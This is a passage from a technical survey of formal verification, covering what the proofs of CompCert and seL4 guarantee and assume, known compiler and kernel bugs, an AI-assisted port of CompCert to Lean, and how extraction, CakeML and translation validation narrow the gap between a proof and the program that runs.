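The theorem means that if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one the source allows. A program's observable behaviour is its sequence of interactions with the outside world, such as printing text, and whether it finishes.

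The theorem uses ⊆ instead of = because C often leaves the compiler a choice. Suppose f prints "f", g prints "g", and a program computes `f() + g()`. C does not fix which call comes first, so the source allows both "fg" and "gf". The compiled program can print "fg" every time, but it cannot print "ff".

The theorem's first condition is that compilation succeeds. CompCert can reject a program, and the theorem does not limit how often this happens. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that CompCert accepts real programs comes only from use and testing.

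The second condition excludes undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array or overflowing a signed integer. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds. *CompCert4Lean* gives a slightly stronger form of the theorem, in which the compiled program must still match the source until the source reaches undefined behaviour, but may do anything after that.

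The theorem also assumes that library and system functions behave the same way for the source and compiled programs. At first it covered only programs compiled in one piece. According to CompCert's news page, version 2.7 extended it in 2016 to files that CompCert compiles separately and a linker then joins. It still doesn't cover code from other compilers.

The theorem does not guarantee that the source program is correct. If a programmer writes a minus sign where a plus sign belongs, the compiled program will subtract. The theorem covers only observable behaviour, which excludes running time, so the compiled program may be slow. CompCert itself may take too long to be useful, since some of its internal searches can run for 10¹² steps before they abort.

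Security needs arguments beyond CompCert's correctness proof. For example, if a program overwrites a password in memory just before it ends, an optimiser can delete the overwrite without changing any observable behaviour, because nothing reads that memory again. Many attacks also exploit array overruns in the source, which are undefined behaviour and so fall outside the proof's guarantee.

### From C to assembly, pass by pass

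CompCert translates a program in a series of small passes, most of which have their own proof. These proofs usually use a method called simulation. A simulation proof starts with a definition of when a state of the original program, meaning its position in the code and the contents of its memory, matches a state of the translated one. It then shows that both programs start in matching states, and that whenever one takes a step, the other can take steps that produce the same events and lead to matching states again. The two programs therefore behave alike however long they run. Chaining together the proofs for the individual passes gives the main theorem.

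| Stage | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Inserts header files and expands abbreviations | Trusted |
| Parsing | Turns text into a syntax tree | Proved to follow a grammar, but with a trusted helper that recognises type names |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | Trusted |
| Type checking | Checks the resulting program | Proved |
| Translation to simpler languages | Breaks expressions and loops into single instructions | Proved |
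| Optimisation | Copies short functions into their callers, computes constants, removes useless code | Proved |
| Register allocation | Assigns values to the processor's few registers | Untrusted, but a proved checker tests every result |
| Assembly generation | Lays out memory and chooses instructions | Proved |
| Expansion and printing | Expands compound instructions and writes assembly text | Trusted |
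| Assembling and linking | Produces the executable file, using another toolchain | Trusted |

The proved part of CompCert has grown. The developers added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. In 2021 they extended the proof to bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word.

### The Csmith experiment

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The team compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug.

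The comparison only works if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, and most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code ensure this. While generating a program, Csmith tracks what each pointer can point to and which variables each expression reads or writes, and it discards any fragment that could cause undefined behaviour.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In a separate test they ran a million random programs through 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM. Depending on the version, GCC produced wrong code for roughly 50 to 430 of them, and LLVM for between 2 and 75,000.

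Many of the bugs were in optimisations that do not depend on the processor. LLVM, for instance, had a rule that simplifies "x = c₁ or x < c₂" to "x < c₂" when c₁ is less than c₂. With c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −3, it compared the constants as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a huge positive number, so it wrongly dropped the case x = 0. Anyone adding this rule to CompCert would have to prove that the two expressions always give the same result, and the proof would fail at x = 0.

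CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors miscompiled a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned and returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover such type conversions.

Two more bugs appeared when a function needed a very large block of memory for its local variables. CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too big for a 16-bit field, because its description of PowerPC left out the field's size limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the bugs did not produce a wrong program.

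After these fixes, Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the early-2011 development version of CompCert and found no more wrong code. They found wrong code from every other compiler they tested. The result is strong evidence that the proved optimisations are correct, though Csmith's test programs did not include floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The best LLVM version failed on only about two programs in a million, so testing alone can also make a compiler very reliable on programs of this kind.

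In the experiment, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, a more encouraging result for independent programs than Knight and Leveson's. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs involve a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs from one compiler to the next. Lean's checkers have less of this protection because they all work on the same exported proofs and follow the same rules.

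### Bugs in the trusted parts

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. They found no bugs in the verified parts. They were not very worried about soundness bugs in Rocq, because a developer would have to trigger one by accident, and both reviewers and tests would have to miss it.

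**Axioms about external functions.** CompCert's proved code calls several programs written in OCaml, such as the register allocator. Rocq represents each of them only by an axiom stating that a function of a certain type exists. A typo in such an axiom, such as "a natural number below 0" instead of "below 10", can introduce a contradiction, which lets Rocq prove any statement. Functions that return different results for the same input are also dangerous, as in Lean's 2023 bug with random bytes. If an OCaml function returns the number of times it has been called, Rocq can prove that two calls return equal numbers, but the running program gets different ones. CompCert's axioms therefore don't specify what values these functions return. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by these axioms or by the extraction of CompCert to OCaml.

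CompCert has misread some C source code. One program declared a global array `t` of three characters, then declared two local arrays on a single line: another `t`, of four characters, and `s`, of the same size as `t`. Under C's rules, `s` should have four characters, but CompCert used the global `t` and gave `s` three. More recent bugs are similar. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, a copy of the February 2026 release notes, lists a fix for the conversion of values in `switch` statements and several for calculations that CompCert does during compilation.

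The tests for *CompCert4Lean* included replays of known CompCert bugs, one of which was still present in version 3.17. If a program uses the name `__stringlit_1`, which C reserves for the compiler, CompCert silently produces a program with wrong output. CompCert doesn't violate the C standard here, because using a reserved name is undefined behaviour, but a programmer would still want a warning.

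CompCert's formal semantics, which defines what C programs do, can differ from the C standard or from what programmers expect. In version 3.10, when a program wrote to a bit field in uninitialised memory, the semantics treated the whole machine word as undefined, including the bits just written. The semantics also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. An optimiser could use that assumption to delete a program's check for running out of memory, and the proof would still hold. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that exploited either flaw.

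CompCert's description of each processor's assembly language lists the registers that a compound instruction overwrites. For three kinds of processor, some of these lists were incomplete. This produced no wrong code, because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept a value in one of them, proved it correct using the faulty list, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

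Most of the bugs were in the last part of CompCert, which expands and prints instructions. The OCaml code that expands a memory copy into single instructions tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same. On four kinds of processor, this produced wrong code that compiled and linked without errors. Another bug printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. The bug persisted because CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name. According to later notes on NewReleases, CompCert had also generated the wrong instruction for reserving a function's memory on x86 processors under Windows.

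Compilers have to agree on where a function finds its arguments if their code is to be linked together. On x86-64 processors, CompCert passes structures, which group several values, differently from GCC. In the tests for *CompCert4Lean*, 20 programs passed structures to functions that GCC had compiled, and those functions read their arguments from the wrong places. All 20 programs worked when the same compiler compiled both sides. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.13* reports another mismatch, in which CompCert used a signed type for wide characters on two platforms whose conventions require an unsigned one.

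Monniaux and Boulmé attribute the bugs mostly to printing rules that are tedious to write, many special cases, and too few systematic tests. They think academic researchers pay too much attention to removing axioms and extraction from the trusted base, and that the priority should be to test CompCert's description of each processor against the real processor. Their bug list supports this view, since a short test of every instruction would have caught the swapped arguments and a better proof checker would not have.

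### CompCert in aircraft and nuclear plants

The German company AbsInt has sold and supported CompCert since 2014. In March 2026 the compiler passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Aviation authorities normally want evidence about the finished program, but according to CompCert's news page, this was the first time anyone could use their compiler to claim credit towards the certification of critical avionics software.

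*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the use of CompCert at Framatome, which builds systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns them into C, and a separately written program checks that the C matches the diagrams. CompCert then compiles the C. Framatome avoids all CompCert extensions that lack a proof, and still tests the finished system in full.

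An earlier nuclear project also checked the linked executable with Valex, an AbsInt tool that compares the executable with CompCert's internal version of the assembly code. This guards against errors in the assembler and linker.

Framatome's generated code contains long runs of memory copies, the operation behind the silent bug on four processors. In Chamois-CompCert, a research version of CompCert, Berard and colleagues moved the difficult part of expanding these copies out of the trusted code and into a proved pass. The trusted code now only translates one simple copy at a time. Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended this kind of change. The proved version can also merge neighbouring copies, and the functions that move input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the change in its production tools.

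### An AI-made port to Lean

Over about six weeks in August and September 2026, one expert directing AI agents translated CompCert 3.17 into Lean. The first verified version of CompCert had taken about three person-years, but the agents had existing proofs to follow. The port includes a proof of the same theorem as the original for x86-64 processors, using only Lean's three standard axioms. It reuses CompCert's unverified code for reading C and printing assembly, so bugs in that code carry over, and it adds an unverified converter between the Lean and OCaml parts.

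The authors then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without changing the theorem or its assumptions. The model wrote three new optimisations and proved them correct. One of them swaps neighbouring instructions that do not depend on each other. After the first instruction, the original and optimised programs have run different instructions, so the simulation proof has to track the difference until both instructions have run.

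On 29 test programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than the original CompCert's output, though compilation took about twice as long. In a matching attempt on the Rocq version, the model gained 2.3% and added no new proved passes. With only one attempt in each system, the comparison is weak evidence about whether Lean or Rocq suits AI better. The model also tuned its choices on the test programs, so other programs may gain less. GCC's output was still faster, taking about 20% less time than the original CompCert's.

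Lean's kernel checked the proofs about these optimisations, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The definitions are a bigger concern, because the agents also translated the formal semantics of C and assembly, and a mistake there would change what the theorem means. The authors compared the port with the original on 18,807 programs and found identical intermediate code after each of nine stages, which is strong evidence that the agents translated those passes correctly.

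But a compiler does not run its own definition of C. If the agents had made one rule too strict, many ordinary programs would count as having undefined behaviour. The theorem would then guarantee almost nothing about them, yet every test would still pass. Only comparing the Lean definition with the Rocq original could reveal this, and AI agents did most of that comparison too.

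## What did seL4 prove, and what did it assume?

The CompCert team could base its specification on the C standard. But no standard describes what an operating-system kernel should do, so the seL4 team had to write its own specification and then prove that the code follows it.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can compromise every program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. It protects memory, switches between programs and carries messages between them. Nearly everything else, including most device drivers, runs as an ordinary program. A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, a token that seL4 manages and that authorises specific operations.

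The team finished its proof in Isabelle on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last `sorry`, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Isabelle and Lean both use `sorry` to mark a gap in a proof.

### One system call at three levels

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the system at three levels of detail. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe what happens after a program uses the system call `seL4_Yield` to give up its turn on the processor. seL4 then has to choose the next thread, or sequence of instructions, to run.

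1. **Abstract specification.** seL4 may switch to any thread that is ready to run, or to the idle thread, which does nothing. This takes a few lines of Isabelle and leaves open how to choose.
2. **Executable specification.** seL4 keeps a queue of threads for each priority. It searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, removes any thread that turns out not to be ready, and switches to the first one that is. If it finds none, it switches to the idle thread. The team wrote this level as a working prototype in the language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle.
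3. **C code.** The queues become an array of linked lists, which the code updates through pointers. Programmers wrote this version by hand for speed, and another tool translated it into Isabelle.

The proof compares the C code with the translation of the Haskell prototype, not with the prototype itself, so a mistake in that translation would do no harm. But if the C were mistranslated, the proof would be about a different program.

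The theorem connecting the levels is a refinement: every run of the more concrete system matches a run that the more abstract one allows. The team proved it by simulation, as CompCert's authors did. Let R(σ, s) mean that the abstract state σ matches the concrete state s. The team had to show, for every possible step, that

if R(σ, s) and the concrete system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′).

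In the example, s′ is the state after the C code has switched to a thread. If the thread was ready to run, the abstract specification allows the same switch, so σ′ exists. If it was still waiting for a message, there is no such σ′ and the proof fails.

Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. In their model, ordinary programs can do anything to the memory they have access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. They also proved that every system call finishes and that seL4 never follows a null pointer.

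The abstract specification is so loose that a kernel could satisfy its scheduling rule by always switching to the idle thread and never running a program. The executable specification rules this out, so readers who care about scheduling need to check that one.

### What the proof cost and what it found

seL4's design and code took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

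Most of the work in the first refinement step went into proving invariants, facts that hold before and after every system call. One of them is that every reference seL4 might use points to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this invariant by leaving a reference to memory that now holds something else. seL4 prevents this with a quick comparison of pointers, and the team needed a chain of further invariants to show that the comparison is enough. The team proved more than 150 invariants in all.

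Because invariants describe the whole system, a small change to the code can require a lot of proof work. Adding capabilities that a program can use only once, to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. By contrast, a new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. According to Lewis (2024), the proof was more than a million lines long after 15 years of adding features and support for new processors.

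Testing, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the second refinement step began in earnest. The proof work exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the system or opened a security hole.

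In a talk that year, Gernot Heiser, one of the paper's co-authors, reported about 460 bugs: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification (Heiser, 2009). The design bugs were more fundamental than those in the C code, and included missing checks on what programs send to seL4 and operations that broke an invariant halfway through.

### Integrity and confidentiality

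The 2009 theorem does not directly state that seL4 keeps programs apart. Later proofs establish three security properties of the specification and carry them over to the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes them as follows:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's access to its resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

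These guarantees depend on how the system is set up. If a developer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the integrity theorem does not protect either from the other.

Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the code, because refinement lets the code settle any choice the specification leaves open. For example, the specification might allow seL4 to run either of two threads next. Code that runs the first when a secret bit is 1 and the second when it is 0 satisfies the specification but reveals the bit.

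The confidentiality theorem therefore applies to domains, groups of threads that take turns on a fixed schedule. Developers used to have to build a single, permanent schedule into seL4. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification project, delivered a verified change that lets a system switch between several fixed schedules (Proofcraft, 2026). For example, a system can use long turns during startup and short ones afterwards.

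The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the results that Proofcraft announced in 2026. The mixed-criticality version adds real-time features for machines, such as cars, that run critical and less critical software together.

| Configuration | C code follows specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, other boards and hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
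| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, except an optimised route for common messages | No | No |

For some Arm and RISC-V versions, a tool also checks the compiled program against the C code (Trustworthy Systems, *The seL4 verification project*). All these proofs are for a single processor core, although most computers now have several (Heiser 2026). Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

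### What the theorems assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The main items are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm handle entry to seL4, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines prepare the machine, and the proof starts after they have run.
- **Hardware.** The processor has to behave as the formal model predicts.
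- **Caches and address translation.** Processors keep copies of recently used data and of the tables that map programs' addresses to physical memory. seL4 has to clear these copies at the right moments. The proof assumes that it does so correctly and that clearing them has no other effect on seL4.
- **Direct memory access.** Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite seL4 itself. Some machines have hardware that restricts this, but no verified configuration takes it into account. The driver for such a device therefore has to be verified too.
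- **Timing.** The confidentiality theorem does not cover information that leaks through how long operations take.

The Foundation considers these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a soundness bug in Isabelle, and one recent bug supports this view. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a bug that let a program crash verified versions of seL4 on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough authority could keep a capability for a page of memory that seL4 no longer had mapped, then ask seL4 to clear the cache for that page. The processor raised an error inside seL4's own code, and the whole system stopped. Every earlier version had this bug. The proof had not exposed it because, in the model, clearing the cache cannot cause an error.

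The same release fixed a fault in how seL4 switches between virtual machines on Arm. The kernel did not properly save and restore one register, so one virtual machine's operating system could overwrite a value belonging to another's. The 64-bit Arm version already had an integrity proof, but that proof assumes the kernel switches registers correctly.

The Foundation nevertheless says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Both statements are accurate, because "verified code" excludes everything on the list. Bugs outside the verified code can still crash a machine, but the distinction helps developers decide where to look for them. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited the unproved code in verified configurations, and Anthropic reported some of the issues they fixed.

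Configurations without a proof have had worse bugs. Version 16.0.0 also closed a hole on x86 that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run any code with seL4's full privileges. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash on x86 that had been present since version 4.0.0. Its *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error on multicore Arm, a kind of error the proof rules out in verified code. Buyers who hear that seL4 is "verified" need to ask whether the proof covers the configuration they are getting.

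### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attacks that exploit how processors work rather than a bug in a program. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If it should not have run them, it discards the results. But the discarded work can leave data in the cache, and a program can detect this because cached data loads faster.

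Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors. The attacking program tries to read a byte of kernel memory without permission. Before the processor blocks the read, it uses the byte to choose which of 256 places in the program's own memory to load. The program then times a read from each place, and the fast one reveals the byte. Spectre instead makes the processor guess wrongly while running the victim's code, so that the victim's own instructions load the secret and leave a trace that can be timed.

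Neither attack contradicts seL4's theorems, because in the hardware model, instructions that the processor discards have no effect and reading memory takes no measurable time. seL4 had no confidentiality theorem for Intel processors, but Spectre also affected many Arm processors, where a valid proof of confidentiality does not protect against it. A larger proof about the same model would not have helped, because the model described the hardware incorrectly.

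The Foundation now acknowledges that its model leaves out known channels. Sison (2026) describes work in Isabelle to add "time protection", a proof that seL4 closes timing channels if the processor provides suitable operations, such as a way to reset its hidden state. The guarantee would still depend on chip makers implementing those operations correctly.

Timing also matters in systems with deadlines, such as car controls. The correctness proof shows that a system call finishes, but not how soon. Heiser's group once calculated worst-case times for an Arm processor that is now mostly obsolete, but could not keep the analysis current because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The group has recently repeated the work for RISC-V processors with open-source designs.

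### Who reads the specification?

Readers who want to understand what the 2009 theorem guarantees have to read the abstract specification, which is 4,900 lines of Isabelle and took about four person-months to write. It is about a third as long as the C code translated into Isabelle, and it uses simple concepts such as sets and lists instead of pointers. But it also describes how programs encode their requests in binary and what errors they can get back, so readers need to know both Isabelle and operating systems.

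There seems to be no public record of how many people outside the verification team have read it all, but some institutions have studied the guarantees closely. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), a speaker from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes ten years of work with seL4, starting with understanding its security guarantees and how they fit the centre's assurance process.

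Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the code could have the same bugs as the specification. Writing the proof exposed about 150 specification bugs because they conflicted with the design or with an invariant. But the proof still succeeds if the specification, design and code all contain the same unintended behavior. The seL4 Foundation therefore tests verified system calls to check that they behave as the developers intended.

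The security theorems also serve as a check on the specification. If it had let programs write to each other's memory without authorisation, nobody could have proved integrity. But a wrong error code would not affect any security property, so someone would have to find it by reading the specification or by testing.

### AI and seL4's proofs

Researchers have begun to test AI provers on seL4's theorems. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* lists results from March 2026 in which Stepwise, a prover built on a Mistral language model, had a success rate of 77.6%. Sledgehammer, a long-established Isabelle tool that passes goals to conventional automatic provers, reached 40.3%. Two other provers based on language models, FVEL and Selene, reached 7.8% and 5.6%.

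Stepwise's score shows that AI can write many of these proofs once someone has stated the theorem. It is weaker evidence that AI can find the right invariants, which took most of the effort in the first refinement step. seL4's proofs have also been public since 2014, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Still, the AI-made port of CompCert suggests that newer agents can handle a whole verified system, not just single theorems.

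If AI agents can also repair proofs, they could make changes like the reply capabilities with much less work. They could also help extend the proofs to x86 virtual machines and multicore systems, where several of the recent serious bugs were.

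## How far does a proof reach the program that runs?

The 2009 seL4 theorem is about Isabelle's translation of seL4's C code. The processor runs a binary compiled by GCC, one of the compilers in which Csmith found bugs. Most verified software has a similar gap between the mathematical model in the proof and the machine code. The gap includes compilers, runtime systems that manage memory, and hand-written code that connects the verified part to files and networks.

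Developers can narrow the gap between a proof and the program that runs by generating the program directly from the proof assistant, proving a compiler correct, or checking a compiler's output after each compilation. Many projects combine these methods.

### Extraction and what it erases

A function defined in Rocq is already a program, but it runs slowly. Rocq can automatically translate it into OCaml, a process called extraction, and an ordinary compiler then turns the OCaml into fast machine code. *Extract*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, does this with an insertion sort that the reader has proved correct. Isabelle has a similar code generator, and Lean's compiler translates Lean definitions into C.

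Extraction discards whatever the program doesn't need when it runs, mainly types and proofs. For example, a function might take a list and a proof that the list is not empty, and return the first element. The proof guarantees that a first element exists, but the function doesn't use the proof to find it. According to Rocq (2025), the erasure step replaces each type or proof with a dummy value called a box. OCaml can't check whether a box stands for a real proof, so hand-written OCaml code could pass the function a box and an empty list.

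Users of ordinary extraction trust Rocq's kernel, the extraction code, the OCaml compiler and any shortcuts they ask for. For example, Rocq's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a user can tell Rocq to represent them as OCaml's machine integers for speed, and machine integers overflow. The theorem that n + 1 is greater than n then fails in the running program when n is the largest machine integer.

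The MetaRocq project, which produced the verified checker for Rocq, has also verified much of this process. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024) proved that erasure is sound. In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) extended the proof to Malfunction, a formal description of an internal language of the OCaml compiler. They chose Malfunction because OCaml itself has no formal specification.

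*Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19* guarantees that a Rocq expression's compiled code produces the equivalent value if the expression uses no axioms, has no unknown inputs and produces plain data, such as a list of numbers. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that exchange functions with unverified OCaml code. Forster and colleagues show that even simple exchanges of this kind can give wrong results or crash the program.

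Version 1.0.0 of the verified tool came out in March 2026 (Rocq, 2026), but it still relies on the unverified Malfunction and OCaml compilers. According to slides from EuroProofNet, the verified erasure is 45,000 lines and the extraction to OCaml is another 20,000, on top of 150,000 lines of theory about Rocq's logic.

### A compiler that compiled itself inside the logic

CompCert has a proof of correctness, but an unverified compiler turns its extracted OCaml code into the program that people run, so the proof doesn't fully cover that program. CakeML avoids this problem.

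CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, with a compiler that its developers proved correct in HOL4 down to machine code. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in 2014, and the verified proof checker Candle runs on it. The team used the compiler to compile itself inside HOL4:

1. The compiler is a mathematical function, *compile*, in HOL4. The team proved that for every valid program p, the machine code *compile*(p) behaves like p, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
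2. A tool translates this function into a CakeML program s, and produces a proof that s computes *compile*.
3. HOL4 works out *compile*(s) by logical inference. The result is a theorem that *compile*(s) = m, where m is a particular sequence of machine-code bytes.
4. By the first theorem m behaves like s, and s computes *compile*. So m is a correct compiler that a processor can run.

No extraction tool or other compiler helps to produce m. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal descriptions of CakeML and of the processor, and a small amount of code that communicates with the operating system. Evaluating a compiler by logical inference is slow, but the developers need to do it only once per release.

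This method works only for programs in CakeML or in a language with a verified translation to it. *Misquoted No More* (2026) cites such a translation from Isabelle. It also cites Peregrine, a project to build a shared code generator for several proof assistants.

### Checking one translation at a time

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998. A separate program checks each output of a compiler against its input, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always right. The compiler can be old, complicated or badly understood, and its developers can change it without repairing a proof.

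Suppose a compiler replaces `x * 2` with `x << 1`, which moves the bits of x one place to the left. Let x be an unsigned 8-bit number. The checker turns the two versions into formulas:

- before: (2 · x) mod 256
- after: the bits of x, moved one place left, with the top bit dropped and a 0 added on the right

It then uses an SMT solver to search for a value of x that makes the two results differ. No such value exists. If x is written as 128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀, where each b is 0 or 1, then doubling x gives 256·b₇ + 128·b₆ + … + 4·b₁ + 2·b₀. Taking this mod 256 removes the first term and leaves the same number that the shift produces, with each remaining bit moved one place left and a 0 in the 1s place. For example, 200 is 11001000 in binary, and both versions give 10010000, or 144. The solver finds that no counterexample exists, and the checker accepts the change.

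A similar change to signed division is wrong. If the compiler replaces `x / 2` with a right shift, the solver can find the counterexample x = −1. Division in C rounds towards zero and gives 0, but the usual signed right shift gives −1.

The checker has to test for refinement, meaning that the new version may produce only results the old one allows. Testing whether the two versions are equal is often too strict, for the same reason that CompCert's theorem uses ⊆ instead of =. LLVM's internal language has a special value, `undef`, which can be a different number each time the program reads it. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that if x is `undef`, `x + x` can be odd, because the two reads might give 3 and 4. But `x * 2` reads x once, so the result is always even. A compiler may therefore replace `x + x` with `x * 2`, but not the reverse. The shift also passes the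 refinement test, because it too reads x only once.

### CompCert's register allocator

A processor has a limited number of registers, so a compiler must decide which variables to keep in them and when to move others to memory. CompCert's original register allocator was proved correct, but it moved variables to and from memory in a very simple way. That was adequate for PowerPC, which has many registers, but not for x86. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, judged that proving a better method correct would be daunting. Instead, they wrote a checker for the allocator's output and proved the checker correct in Rocq.

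The checker works backwards through each function, keeping a list of equations between variables and registers. Suppose the source computes t = x + 1 and then t + x, and the allocator puts both x and t in the register EAX. The second addition is correct only if t = EAX and x = EAX just before it. But the first addition overwrites EAX with t, so the checker can't establish that x = EAX, and it rejects the code.

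If the allocator puts t in EBX, the second addition requires t = EBX and x = EAX. The first instruction makes t = EBX true and does not change EAX, so the checker only has to confirm x = EAX, which holds if the function received x in that register.

Rideau and Leroy's checker was a prototype in 2010, but Verimag's *The CompCert verified compiler* shows that a later version of CompCert validates register allocation this way. Proving the checker correct gives as strong a guarantee of correct output as proving the allocator correct. However, the checker may reject a correct result, and compilation then fails.

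### The seL4 binary

The seL4 team tried compiling its C code with CompCert, but *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein) calls the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's definition of C, written in Rocq, might differ from the Isabelle definition that the seL4 proof uses. Operating-system code also deliberately breaks the C standard in places, and the two definitions are most likely to disagree there.

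In 2013 they instead compared GCC's output directly with the Isabelle version of the C code. A tool in HOL4 turned the binary's 11,736 instructions into mathematical functions and proved that these functions match a detailed model of Arm processors. Other tools converted both the C code and these functions into a simple common language. SMT solvers then tried to prove, one function at a time, that the binary refines the C. For a loop, the checker searched for a point in each version where the two executions correspond, and used induction to show that they continue to correspond.

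| | GCC 4.5.1, `-O1` (light optimisation) | GCC 4.5.1, `-O2` (seL4's usual setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Outside the method's scope | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At `-O1`, the proof covers every function that the earlier C proof had verified. The 26 functions it leaves out are mostly direct hardware operations, which the C proof had also left out. At `-O2`, GCC restructures loops in ways the checker couldn't handle and copies hardware operations into many more functions. System calls are 15–20% slower at `-O1` than at `-O2`.

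Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, but their binary proof also removes the need to trust Isabelle's translation of the C code. The correctness proof and the binary proof use the same translation. If the translation misrepresented a line in a way that mattered, the binary would not match it and the binary proof would fail.

Users still have to trust the Arm model, the comparison tool and the SMT solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, a 2014 follow-up, aims to replay the result with more dependable tools.

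### Alive2 and LLVM

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, far too many to prove correct at present. Alive2 checks individual optimisations by comparing LLVM's intermediate code for a program before and after each one. It unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss a bug that appears in a later iteration. Alive2's developers accepted this limit because they wanted an automatic tool with no false alarms.

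Lopes and colleagues began running Alive2 continuously on LLVM's own tests in 2019. By 2021 they had reported 47 new bugs, and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them. Some were programming mistakes, but others arose because the developers disagreed about what LLVM's internal language means. The `select` instruction, which chooses between two values, had at least five possible meanings when one of its inputs was undefined, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each part could be correct by its own definition while the compiler still produced wrong programs. The team helped the developers agree on one meaning and contributed eight corrections to the language's reference manual.

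### What each method costs

| Method | What users still trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | The kernel, the extraction code, and the target language's compiler and runtime | Little extra work |
| Verified extraction to OCaml | The kernel, the Malfunction and OCaml compilers, and unverified code that exchanges functions with the program | A very large proof, which users can share |
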